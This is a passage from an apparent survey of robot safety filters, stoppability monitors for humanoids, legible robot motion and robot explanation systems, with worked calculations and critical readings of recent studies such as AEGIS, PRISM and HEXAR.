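The filter in the kitchen needed the forearm's position. A VLA receives only images and an instruction, so the obstacle's position and shape have to be supplied separately. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS that estimates both from the same images and instruction, with the help of depth cameras.

AEGIS gives the instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as a milk carton. An object detector draws a box around that object, and two depth cameras with different views turn the pixels in the box into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that encloses it. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper,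 and a barrier function keeps the two apart. The barrier function calculation takes 0.36 milliseconds, and the policy takes about 47 times as long.

Obstacles rarely block the arm in the original Libero tasks, so Hu and colleagues made a harder set, SafeLIBERO. It has 16 simulated tasks in two layouts each, one with an obstacle close to the target object and one with it farther away but in the arm's path. Each layout gets 50 attempts, for 1,600 in all. An attempt counts as a collision if the obstacle moves at all, even if the robot goes on to complete the task. The researchers added AEGIS to π0.5, a leading VLA at the time, without retraining the model, and also tested a version of OpenVLA.

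| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts without a collision | 15.1% | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Attempts that completed the task | 22.8% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Average steps per attempt | 323 | 278 | 262 |

The filter made the robot more useful as well as safer. Without it, the arm often got stuck against the obstacle or knocked it onto the target object.

### What the guarantee covers

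Hu and colleagues describe AEGIS as having theoretical guarantees, yet the robot still hit the obstacle in 22% of attempts, or about 350 times. The theorem guarantees that the gripper never touches the obstacle only if the software has picked the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose both that object and the gripper. If the vision-language model identifies the mug as the obstacle when the wine bottle is in the way, the guarantee covers only the mug, and the gripper can still hit the bottle.

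The paper attributes the remaining collisions to failures the theorem does not cover. The model may name the wrong object, the detector may draw the box in the wrong place, or the ellipsoid may be too small. For example, discarding a fifth of the points could remove a mug's handle with the noise. The arm links behind the gripper have no ellipsoid, so they can also hit things. The paper does not report how often each failure happened, which an engineer would need to know to decide what to repair.

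An investigator may also be unable to detect these failures from the filter's own data. The software calculates *h* from the ellipsoid it has fitted, so *h* can stay positive while the arm knocks over a bottle that the ellipsoid doesn't cover.

Hu and colleagues' results are good evidence that a filter can stop a VLA from knocking things over, but AEGIS would protect a person even less reliably than it protects a bottle. Its guarantee applies only to the ellipsoid it fits around a single object before the arm starts to move, so it would not cover a hand that reaches in later. The paper leaves fast-moving obstacles to future work.

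### Building the barrier into the policy

A filter can also push a policy into situations its training data didn't cover. Hu and colleagues report that after avoiding an obstacle, a robot arm was sometimes higher or farther to the side than in the training data, and it then moved erratically and failed to finish its task. This resembles the compounding error of imitation learning, except that the filter causes the initial deviation.

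*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* describes a way to apply the barrier earlier, while the policy is still generating a movement. Many VLAs produce a chunk of actions by *flow matching*. They start with random numbers and adjust them in small steps until the numbers form a plausible movement. The method corrects these adjustments so that the finished chunk already stays within the barrier.

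A chunk has many actions, each with its own spare distance *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The method combines them into one smooth number, for which the standard formula is

*H* = −(1/*κ*) ln(*e*^(−*κh*₁) + *e*^(−*κh*₂) + …)

*H* is always a little below the smallest spare distance, so if *H* is positive, every action in the chunk is safe. For spare distances of 10, 4 and 3 centimetres and *κ* = 1 per centimetre, *H* is 2.7 centimetres. A larger *κ* would bring it closer to 3.

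In more than 150 trials on a real arm, the unfiltered policy stayed out of the forbidden areas 15% of the time, the policy with an external filter 68%, and the policy with the built-in barrier 100%. The policy with the built-in barrier also completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 75% for the unfiltered policy and 68% for the one with the external filter. The forbidden areas were simple shapes, a flat plane and a sphere, so the trials did not test whether software can find an obstacle. An accurate external filter should do much better than 68% with such shapes, so the result may reflect a weakness of that particular filter. If 50 of the trials used the built-in barrier, its true violation rate could still be as high as 6%.

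The built-in barrier is also less independent than Kim and colleagues want, because a fault in the software that generates the actions could disable the check as well. A maker could use the built-in barrier to keep movements smooth and a separate filter to catch unsafe actions that the barrier misses.

### Keeping a checked stop in reserve

A filter is safer if its fallback has already passed a check. Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff applied this idea to robot arms trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns by trial and error. The policy has to try bad movements to learn, so it needs a filter during training as well as afterwards.

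A program called a *shield* takes each short movement the policy proposes and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end. It calculates everywhere the arm could be during the movement and braking, and everywhere a nearby person could reach in that time. If the person can't reach the arm before it has stopped, the shield allows the movement. Otherwise the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre from the previous cycle that passed this test. The arm is therefore always at rest before anyone can touch it, however little the policy has learned.

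In later work with colleagues, they let the arm keep moving at contact but limited its kinetic energy according to which part of the body it might hit and whether it could clamp that part. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms could move at about 0.56 metres a second and stay within the energy limit for a bump to the chest. This allows closer cooperation than requiring a complete stop, but the guarantee then depends on pain and injury thresholds as well as geometry.

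### Stopping a robot that has to balance

These fallbacks work because an arm on a fixed base can stand still, whereas a humanoid falls if an emergency button cuts its power.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company added a safety controller outside its humanoid Digit, and the robot fell over when communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board, separate from the main software, and added a *category 1* stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that such a stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power.

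A powered stop can go wrong too. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* points out that a humanoid may be holding something, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people when it tries to return to a neutral pose. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Siemens therefore built PRISM, a program that estimates at each moment whether a stop would succeed. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the quantity it estimates as

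*V*(*x*) = the probability that the fallback, if triggered in state *x*, brings the robot to a stable stand in time, without a fall or collision

PRISM treats a state as stoppable if its estimate of *V* is above a chosen threshold. This is a form of reachability analysis for one fixed fallback instead of the best possible manoeuvre. A humanoid has too many variables for the grid method, so PRISM estimates *V* with a neural network, which makes the result a prediction rather than a guarantee.

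The test robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. To train the monitor, the researchers copied states from such runs into a simulator, triggered the fallback and recorded what happened. In most states the stop succeeds easily, so PRISM takes extra samples from the parts of the movement where its predictions have been poor. In simulation, the monitor identified 87.9% of the states in which the stop would fail after training on 7,339 samples. With evenly spaced samples from the same number of runs, it identified 89.2% after training on 12,564.

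The threshold determines how cautious the monitor is. These are three of the settings that Sun and colleagues tried in simulation:

| Setting | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99.4% | 62% |
| Intermediate | 94% | 94% |
| Permissive | 82% | 99% |

On five new runs of the physical G1, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of unstoppable states and 70.0% of stoppable ones. If 35% of those states were unstoppable, as in the training data, it would have flagged about 33 of the 35 unstoppable states in every 100 and raised about 20 false alarms. The researchers used the simulator to label the states, so these figures do not show how often the real robot would have stopped safely.

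The figures also provide little evidence about falls, because in most of the unstoppable states the robot's legs were still and its arms hit something on their way back to the neutral pose. When the researchers made the simulated floor less slippery, the monitor recognised only 74.7% of unstoppable states, down from 88.8%, because the robot tripped over its own feet when it braked, which had not happened in training.

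Sun and colleagues go too far in arguing that recognising over 99% of unstoppable states satisfies the risk reduction required for SIL 2, a reliability grade in industrial safety standards. Their 99.4% figure comes from a simulation of one task, at a setting that rejects more than a third of the safe states. SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours for a safety function in continuous use, and it also covers hardware faults and how engineers develop the software.

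PRISM currently warns a human operator, who decides what to do. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that chooses its response automatically. It attempts a stop only if two estimates both indicate that stopping is possible. Otherwise, it switches to a damping mode, in which the joints resist movement as the robot falls. If nobody is underneath the robot, a damped fall may well be better than a failed stop.

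### Digit 5

Agility says its newest humanoid, Digit 5, responds to people nearby by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

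Sitting reduces the energy a robot releases if it falls and makes it harder to tip over. If the centre of mass of a 66-kilogram robot can drop by only 0.3 metres instead of 0.8, a fall releases 194 joules instead of 518. But sitting down takes time, and assuming it takes two seconds, the robot would have to start while a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second was still 3.2 metres away.

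Agility aims for *cooperative safety*, in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance, without deliberate contact. Before the launch, Agility's chief executive said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company had solved the problem. Agility has described the main parts of the solution, including an Nvidia computer that runs the software for detecting people. Claims Journal reports that the robot uses sounds and lights or other visual signals to warn people when it is about to move.

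None of these accounts reports the figures that would show whether the design works: how often the detector misses a person, how long the robot takes to sit, and how often it falls on the way down. PRISM is much further from everyday use, but its developers have published its error rates, including the unfavorable ones. Agility's claim is best treated as a manufacturer's statement about a product that will not ship until 2027, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026).

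Like AEGIS, Digit 5 relies on AI to detect what it should avoid, so it won't sit if it fails to detect a person. Koetsier reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics to add a hand-held stop control and safety systems that extend beyond the robot's own sensors. A sensor on a warehouse wall could detect someone behind a corner before the robot can.

### Halting too often or too suddenly

AEGIS reduced the average number of steps and helped the robot finish more tasks, which counters the common objection that filters make robots stop all the time. But it dealt with one stationary object, and systems that try to predict trouble raise many more false alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple monitor to predict OpenVLA's failures from activity inside the network. In failed attempts, it scored 0.972 at separating the steps just before the failure from the other steps, where 1 is perfect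 and 0.5 is guessing. But it also gave an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt when there was no visual disturbance, so if every warning stopped the robot, somebody would have to restart it about three times per attempt.

False alarms can be dangerous because a robot that often stops needlessly gives people more occasions to approach it when it may start again. Many of the deaths in Layne's study happened while a worker was clearing a jam or tracing a fault.

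AEGIS sets *α* to 10 per second, which makes it act suddenly. A gripper approaching an obstacle at 0.2 metres a second doesn't slow down until it is 2 centimetres away. That is fine for a milk carton, but it gives a person almost no sign that the robot will stop. With *α* = 2, the gripper would begin to slow at 10 centimetres. Another option is to adjust every command, not only the dangerous ones. The air hockey layer of Tölle and colleagues does this by converting each command into a movement that stays within the limits.

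There is little evidence on how people experience these interventions. For Digit 5, the only evidence is journalists' reactions to a video. Pearl, who resents having to step aside for delivery robots, thought the crouch looked like deep respect for humanity, while Tangermann saw apparent fear and found it oddly reassuring. Their reactions suggest that people will see emotion in a movement that makes a robot more stable. They don't show whether workers who meet the robot many times a shift will find the crouch reassuring, annoying or easy to ignore.

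### What a filter can explain

In the kitchen example, the filter can store a short record of each intervention:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Active constraint | Stay 20 cm from the forearm |
| Spare distance | 10 cm |
| Approach speed the policy proposed | 0.5 m/s |
| Approach speed the filter sent | 0.2 m/s |

An operator who asks why the arm slowed down can find the exact reason in this record. It matches what the program did because the same numbers determined the command. A language model's later description of the robot's behaviour is not guaranteed to match. Engineers can also use the records to spot problems before anyone gets hurt. If a policy needed correction ten times an hour before an update and fifty times an hour after it, they should investigate, even if the filter prevented every collision.

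The record is only as accurate as the sensors and the software that interprets them. If the system misidentified a loaf of bread as a forearm, the answer still describes the filter's calculation correctly but is wrong about what was in the kitchen.

Neither the braking proof nor the record shows why the policy moved the hand towards the forearm. The policy may have been reaching for a bowl behind the person, mistaken the forearm for a cucumber, or drifted away from the movements it learned. Each cause would need a different repair, but all three produce the same record because the filter receives only the proposed speed.

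A filter does not record a problem when a command satisfies its constraints. For example, if the robot slowly and smoothly offers a knife to a child, and no constraint mentions knives, the filter will log that it changed nothing.

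## What people can read from a robot's motion

The person at the counter can't see the filter's log, so they have to watch the robot's hand move to tell whether it is coming toward them.

People routinely infer each other's goals from movement by assuming that whoever is moving takes a fairly direct route to something. Psychologists call this assumption the principle of rational action, and even infants show surprise when an action makes no sense for its goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) turned the principle into a mathematical theory of how robots should move.

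In this theory, legibility and predictability depend on opposite inferences. A motion is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, and predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to how people write more neatly for a reader than in a diary.

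### From a path to a goal

Suppose a robot's hand has moved from its starting point *S* to a point *Q*, and an onlooker wonders which of several objects it will pick up. According to the theory, the probability they give to an object *G* is

*P*(*G* | path so far) = *P*(*G*) × *e*^(*V*(*S*, *G*) − *C* − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / *Z*

*P*(*G*) is how likely the onlooker thought *G* was before the hand moved. *C* is the cost of the path so far, which could be its length. *V*(*Q*, *G*) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the hand's present position to *G*, and *V*(*S*, *G*) is the lowest possible cost of getting there from the start. *Z* makes the probabilities of all the objects add up to 1.

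The exponent compares the costs of two routes to the same object, *G*. The route through *Q* has cost *C* + *V*(*Q*, *G*), and the direct route has cost *V*(*S*, *G*). The difference is the cost of the detour the robot would have made if *G* were its goal. The bigger that detour, the less likely *G* seems to the onlooker.

### Two cups

In this example, a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and two cups stand at (−0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5), in metres. The onlooker at first considers both cups equally likely goals. The penalty for a path is its length times 20 per metre, an assumed value at which a 10-centimetre detour makes a goal about seven times less likely.

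If the hand moves straight towards the right cup, it is at (0.05, 0.25) halfway. Passing through that point adds nothing to the path to the right cup, but would add 3.7 centimetres to the path to the left one. The left cup therefore gets a weight of *e*^(−0.73), or 0.48, against 1 for the right cup, and the onlooker gives the right cup a probability of 1/1.48, or 68%.

If the hand swings out to the right and passes through (0.12, 0.25), the detour is 1.8 centimetres for the right cup and 10 centimetres for the left one. The weights are then 0.69 and 0.13, so the onlooker assigns the right cup an 84% probability.

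| Distance the hand has moved forward | Probability of the right cup, straight path | Probability of the right cup, bowed path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 12.5 cm | 56% | 65% |
| 25 cm | 68% | 84% |
| 37.5 cm | 85% | 92% |

The bowed path is more legible than the straight one, because an onlooker is almost as sure of the robot's goal a quarter of the way along it as they would be halfway along the straight path. It is also less predictable, because someone who already knew that the robot was going for the right cup would expect the straight path. In this model, the bowed path to that cup is only 0.69 times as likely as the straight one.

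By the formula, a more exaggerated swing through (0.3, 0.25) would raise the probability to 95%, though the path would be 20 centimetres longer and 55 times less likely than the straight one. People's judgments stop matching the formula when the exaggeration goes too far. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), exaggeration helped people with no robotics training as long as the path stayed within a set limit on how unexpected it could be. Beyond that limit, the motion confused them and made them less confident that they knew the goal.

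### Putting numbers on expectations

Pagliarani and colleagues propose a score for each property. Their predictability score is the average log-likelihood per step of the whole path, given the goal and the situation:

*M*pred = (1/*N*) ln *p*(path | goal, situation)

Here *N* is the number of steps and *p* comes from a model of what people expect. Their legibility score is an average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the onlooker gives to the true goal. A weight *w* that falls with time makes early recognition count for more:

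*M*leg = ∫ *w*(*t*) *P*(goal | path up to *t*) d*t* / ∫ *w*(*t*) d*t*

With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four rows of the table, the straight path scores 0.59 for legibility and the bowed path scores 0.65. If each path has ten steps, the bowed path scores 0.036 lower than the straight one for predictability.

Both scores depend on how accurately the model captures people's expectations, and path length is a crude model. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest building the model from people's demonstrations of how they would carry out the movement, then correcting it with records of when people stop or redirect the robot. Suppose two paths are equally common in the demonstrations, but people let the robot finish 90% of the time on one and 60% on the other. The corrected model would assign them probabilities of 60% and 40%.

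An average can also hide the most important moment. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many ordinary trials, so they want researchers to report rare and extreme behaviour separately.

### Making tea with a robot

In early experiments, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people a moving point, a two-armed robot or a human, and confirmed that legible and predictable motion can differ in practice as well as in theory. But correctly guessing a robot's goal doesn't necessarily help people work with it. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders alongside a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to fetch the ingredients for that colour.

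Each person worked with three kinds of motion. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist about on the way. Predictable motion took an efficient path, and legible motion exaggerated its direction. When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with it. When the cups stood farther apart, there was no difference. Functional motion was the slowest to understand, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths.

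People guessed sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but total task time did not differ significantly, partly because some people who guessed early then looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 people preferred the legible motion, but they didn't feel any safer with it.

They also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, which contradicts the theory. In a follow-up, Dragan and colleagues showed videos to 16 people who did not have to guess a goal, and these people chose the efficient path as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. When a movement makes a job easier, people seem to decide afterwards that they had expected it. Questionnaires about predictability should therefore count for less than tests in which people predict what the robot will do next.

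The reactions to functional motion matter for learned policies, which can also make a robot move erratically. Some participants thought the robot was searching for a cup, and one said it had "tricked me". A few leaned away, but most kept working right beside the moving arm. The researchers suspect that being in a laboratory made people trust the robot too much. Whatever the reason, a designer can't count on strange motion to keep people at a distance.

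### Passing in a hallway

A pedestrian in a corridor can usually see which end a robot is heading for, so it is more useful to know which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) is mainly about the difference between these two kinds of information. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a wheeled robot came towards them at about 0.33 metres a second. The robot used the same planning method throughout, with five different rules for what its motion should make clear.

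| What the robot's path made clear | Competence rating (1–9) | Discomfort rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, exaggerating the side on which the two were already starting to pass | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Passing side, choosing the side the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Passing side, chosen at random beforehand | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Nothing in particular, beyond avoiding a collision | 5.05 | 2.53 |
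| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 |

The destination rule did worst, even though it follows the original theory most closely. The most direct path to the end of a hallway also makes the destination clear, so the rule did not make the robot move aside early. People sped up and slowed down most abruptly with this rule, and some complained that the robot "ignored my location".

The two best-rated rules adapted to the person as well as communicating. One participant praised the robot for "giving me space", which is about how it accommodated them rather than how legible its motion was. The random rule helps to separate the two effects because it didn't adapt to anyone. Although it was rated no better than plain collision avoidance, people walked more smoothly with it, which is reasonable evidence that committing to a side early helps by itself. However, none of the rules significantly changed how strongly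 people agreed that they could quickly tell where the robot was going.

Goyal and colleagues ran a second study, also with 45 people, and found that legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, though the pedestrians' ratings did not consistently reflect this benefit. The researchers model inattention by dividing every cost in the goal formula by a number that grows with distraction. Doubling that number in the two-cup example lowers the onlooker's confidence halfway along the path from 68% to 59% for the straight path and from 84% to 69% for the bowed one. A distracted person would learn about as much from the bowed path as an attentive person learns from the straight one.

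### Showing a guess or a failure

Some people with motor impairments steer a robot arm with a joystick while software predicts what they are reaching for and helps. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell whether the prediction is correct. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the arm bend its path to show which object the software had predicted.

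In a simulation, 20 people were asked halfway through each attempt which object the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they answered correctly in 54% of attempts, little better than a coin toss. With moderately legible assistance, they were right in 96%. Doubling the emphasis on legibility raised this to 99%, but people didn't feel they had worked with the robot any better, and some found it too assertive.

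Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their steering effort by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. The user might notice the error sooner, but in this design the robot also takes more control when it is confident, so it would be harder to overrule.

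Motion can also show why a robot has stopped. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, studied robots that get stuck, for example because a cup is too heavy or a door is locked. Their program keeps the hand where it got stuck and moves the elbow, shoulder and base in the direction the hand would have gone. A robot that can't lift a cup raises its elbow, lowers it more slowly, and repeats this twice.

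A group of 120 people watched videos of five such tasks. Half saw these movements, and the other half saw the robot repeat the failed action. When asked to rank four possible goals, 95% of the first group put the correct one first, compared with 60% of the second. The true cause of the failure rose from an average rank of 3.0 to 2.0 among five candidates. The method doesn't cover a robot that has lost its grip or failed to see something.

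Participants also became more willing to help the robot, which Kwon and colleagues count as a success. Helping a strong robot could be as dangerous as clearing a jammed machine, because a robot heaving at a stuck door is still powered on. The robot would be safer to help if it showed the problem briefly, then backed away and locked its joints before anyone came near.

### Legible motion from learned policies

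The planners in these experiments could calculate a legible path because engineers gave them a list of goals and a function for scoring paths, which a learned policy doesn't have. Sinha and colleagues note that developers train most large robot models to complete tasks, and they call it an open question whether such models can produce legible or predictable motion. Developers might train a model to move this way or steer it while it runs.

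*Diffusion policies* turn random numbers into a movement, much as flow matching does. Legibility Diffuser, an early system, pushes this process towards paths that distinguish one goal from another. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), the system ignores how ambiguous the scene is, and engineers have to tune the strength of the push by hand.

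*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a policy with an adjustable setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous path, through 0 for the predictable one, to 1 for the most legible. At the legible end, it equalled Legibility Diffuser on two calculated scores and still completed every task. These scores are evidence that a learned policy can change its path on request, but not that a person would understand the path sooner, since Dragan and Srinivasa found that a formula's scores stop matching people's understanding once a path becomes strange enough. Someone could also use the setting to make a robot's goal harder to guess.

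### Gaze, lights and projected paths

A robot could signal its goal without bending its path by turning its head towards the cup, lighting a lamp or projecting its route onto the table. In the goal formula, such signals change *P*(*G*), the onlooker's belief about the goal before the hand moves. Suppose a glance makes the right cup three times as likely as the left one. Halfway along the straight path, the onlooker would then give the right cup a probability of 86%, slightly higher than with the bowed path and no glance, and the hand would travel no extra distance.

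A misleading glance makes the robot's goal correspondingly harder to read. If the robot looks at the left cup while its hand goes straight to the right one, the onlooker still assigns the right cup a probability of only 41% halfway through the reach. Pagliarani and colleagues mention this kind of conflict, in which a humanoid's gaze suggests one person and its reach suggests another.

Liu and colleagues favour motion because a separate display needs extra hardware and divides users' attention between the display and the arm. This argument is weaker for a line projected just ahead of the robot, where a pedestrian may already be looking. The tea, hallway, joystick and stuck-robot experiments varied only the motion, so they can't show which signal works best. In the street study, commuters ignored an animated flag pole but glanced over when they heard a sound, which suggests that the best signal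 depends heavily on whether people are already looking at the robot.

### When a clear path is unclear to someone else

A path that distinguishes two goals can confuse an onlooker who sees three. If a third cup is placed at (0.3, 0.5), to the right of the other two, the bowed path to the middle cup lies almost on the direct route to the new one. When the robot is halfway along the bowed path, the onlooker gives the middle cup a 39% probability and the new cup 54%. On the straight path they would have given the middle cup 48%, so the bend makes the motion misleading. A kitchen counter may hold twenty objects, but Liu and colleagues used only two targets, and they say that cluttered scenes remain untested.

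What people can read from a robot's motion also depends on where they sit. Someone across the table from the robot sees the hand swing sideways, while someone at the right-hand end, looking along the row of cups, sees one cup behind the other and the hand coming towards them. Goyal and colleagues describe planners that keep the informative part of a movement within a person's field of view, but when several people watch from different sides, one path may not be clear to all.

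Exaggerated motion can also bring the robot's hand closer to people. Suppose someone's forearm rests 30 centimetres to the right of the hand's starting point. The straight path to the right cup stays at least 20 centimetres from the forearm, but the bowed path comes within 18 centimetres. The filter from the kitchen example, which keeps the hand 20 centimetres from a forearm, would flatten the bend and remove part of the signal.

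A bowed path is longer than a straight one, so the hand must either take more time or move faster. In the tea experiment, all the movements had the same duration. Keeping the duration the same in the two-cup example would require the hand to move 3.6% faster on the modest bend, adding 7% to its kinetic energy. On the wild swing, it would have to move 39% faster and would have nearly twice the energy if it hit someone. A maker who has to respect a contact limit should let the movement take longer.

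People's expectations may also depend on who they are. Conventions about which side to pass on differ between places, and a model of expectations reflects the people who supplied the demonstrations. Goyal and colleagues recruited their first group at a university. Its members were 22 years old on average and fairly familiar with robots. Kwon and colleagues recruited only Americans, through an online marketplace. Wallkötter and colleagues found that online studies are common in this field and defend them as a way to isolate one aspect of a robot's behaviour. That is reasonable for a first test, but people watching a video aren't at risk of being hit, so they have no reason to flinch as they might near a real robot. All these samples are weak evidence of what a toddler or someone with poor eyesight would expect.

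### Does legible motion prevent contact?

None of these experiments shows that it does. The tea study measured how quickly people identified a cup and how they felt about the robot. The joystick study measured effort, time and ratings. The hallway study came closest, since people thought a robot that made only its destination clear was more likely to bump into them than one that adapted its passing side. But that result shows only what people expected, and smoother walking is only indirect evidence of fewer collisions.

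Contact would be hard to measure directly. The first hallway study recorded about 270 encounters for each rule. Even if none of them had ended in contact, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.1%. If people and robots touch by accident once in 10,000 encounters, and legible motion halves this rate, researchers would need about 470,000 encounters with each kind of motion to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a company with a large fleet could collect that many.

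Smaller studies could record how close people and robots come and how often people pull back to protect themselves. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend counting these withdrawals. Both events are far more frequent than injuries, but they may not fall at the same rate as injuries do.

Legible motion might increase some risks. In the tea study, people who identified the cup sooner could also start reaching sooner, while the robot's arm was still moving. This does no harm if the robot continues to the cup it seemed to be reaching for. But if a learned policy changes its target halfway, or a filter diverts the hand, a person who read the early motion correctly may already have an arm in the robot's new path.

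## What spoken and written explanations do for people near a robot

When a robot's hand swerves away from the cup it seemed to be reaching for, there is no time for a spoken or written explanation. Once the arm has stopped, words can answer questions that motion can't. If an arm has frozen above a counter, it may have a faulty motor, it may be waiting for someone to move, or its camera may no longer detect the cup, and the person standing next to it needs to respond differently in each case.

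### Where the words come from

Some robots follow a *behaviour tree*, a branching list of checks and actions that the software works through in order. Suppose a robot lifts a cup only if the cup is visible to its camera, upright, and within 80 centimetres. The robot finds a cup 60 centimetres away, lying on its side, and leaves it there. To explain this, a program changes one recorded value at a time and runs the checks again. The outcome changes only when the cup is recorded as upright, so the robot can say, "Had the cup been upright, I would have lifted it."

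This is a *counterfactual* explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. If the cup had also been a metre away, no single change would have been enough, and the explanation would have needed two. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places counterfactuals at the top of a "ladder of causation", above noticing regularities and predicting the effects of an action. A robot needs a model of cause and effect to produce counterfactuals, and a behaviour tree provides one for the robot's own decisions.

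A second method uses logs, the time-stamped messages that a robot's programs write as they run. A language model receives these messages with the person's question and writes an answer. It can answer questions that no programmer foresaw, but it can also combine accurate log entries into a false explanation.

A third method describes what the camera sees. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025) had one model caption a wheeled robot's images and a language model decide whether the scene was hazardous, blocked or clear. The system was right in 114 of 125 trials, though the hazards were large printed pictures that filled most of the camera's view. Answers took between 2.5 and 25.2 seconds. One of the robot's test runs lasted only about 23 seconds, so the slowest answers would have come after the run ended. A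 caption explains why the robot turned only if the program that steered it used the same information.

### HEXAR: choosing the right explainer

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) combines several explanation methods on one household robot, with a separate explainer for each of five parts of its software. Language models explain the task planner and the navigation system. Counterfactuals explain why the robot failed to get help from a person, and a fixed sentence covers the one known fault in its speech program. The fifth explainer ranks the ingredients that led the robot to recommend a particular pizza.

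When someone asks a question, a selector first checks whether any step failed or the plan was invalid. If so, it calls the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

The researchers staged 20 situations, such as a robot still plugged into its charger or a person who refused to help. They made three versions of each situation and asked three questions about each version, which gave 180 explanations from HEXAR. They also collected 180 explanations from each of two alternatives: a single language model that read all the logs, and a variant in which all five explainers answered and a language model merged their answers.

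| | HEXAR | Five explainers, merged | One language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the true cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included something false | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Named the true cause and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 10.05 s | 7.86 s |

The merged version shows that extra information can do harm. In one test, the robot hadn't delivered a coffee because it was charging, which disables autonomous driving. HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged version gave it too, but added that the plan had wrongly skipped the kitchen. An owner who believed this would have looked for a fault in the planner.

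Three of the paper's authors graded the answers without knowing which method had produced them. No users took part. The language model had 14 billion parameters and ran on a consumer graphics card, so a much stronger model would probably get better results on its own than those in the last column.

HEXAR also depends on software with separate parts that record what they do. If a VLA turns images directly into movements, the selector has no failed step to find. This version also calls only one explainer, so it has no explainer for a fault that arises between two parts, such as the mismatched timing that Sinha and colleagues warned about.

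### When people want to be told

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of robots that succeeded, made errors or could not do what someone had asked, and asked whether and how the robot should communicate. Explaining why was one of the two most popular responses in every kind of situation except ordinary success. Apologising and asking for help suited far fewer situations.

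People seem to want explanations when a robot surprises them, as they did in the kitchen study *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025). Participants preferred short explanations that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstance. For example, a robot that puts down a plate it has just picked up might say that it can't open the dishwasher with its hands full.

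A gesture is a poor substitute for an explanation. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. They wanted an explanation in all six versions, including those in which the robot shook its head. Apologies don't help much either. In *Influence of different explanation types* (2024), a study of robot navigation, people rated explanations that named a constraint highly and apologetic ones poorly.

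People also make assumptions about what a robot can perceive. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 British residents a picture of one of three household robots and asked what explanations they would expect from it. The least human-looking was a machine with a single arm, and the most could pass for a woman in a photograph. The share of explanations that credited the robot with perception, wishes or thought, as in "It saw creases in the fabric", ranged from 64% for the least human-looking robot to 74% for the most.

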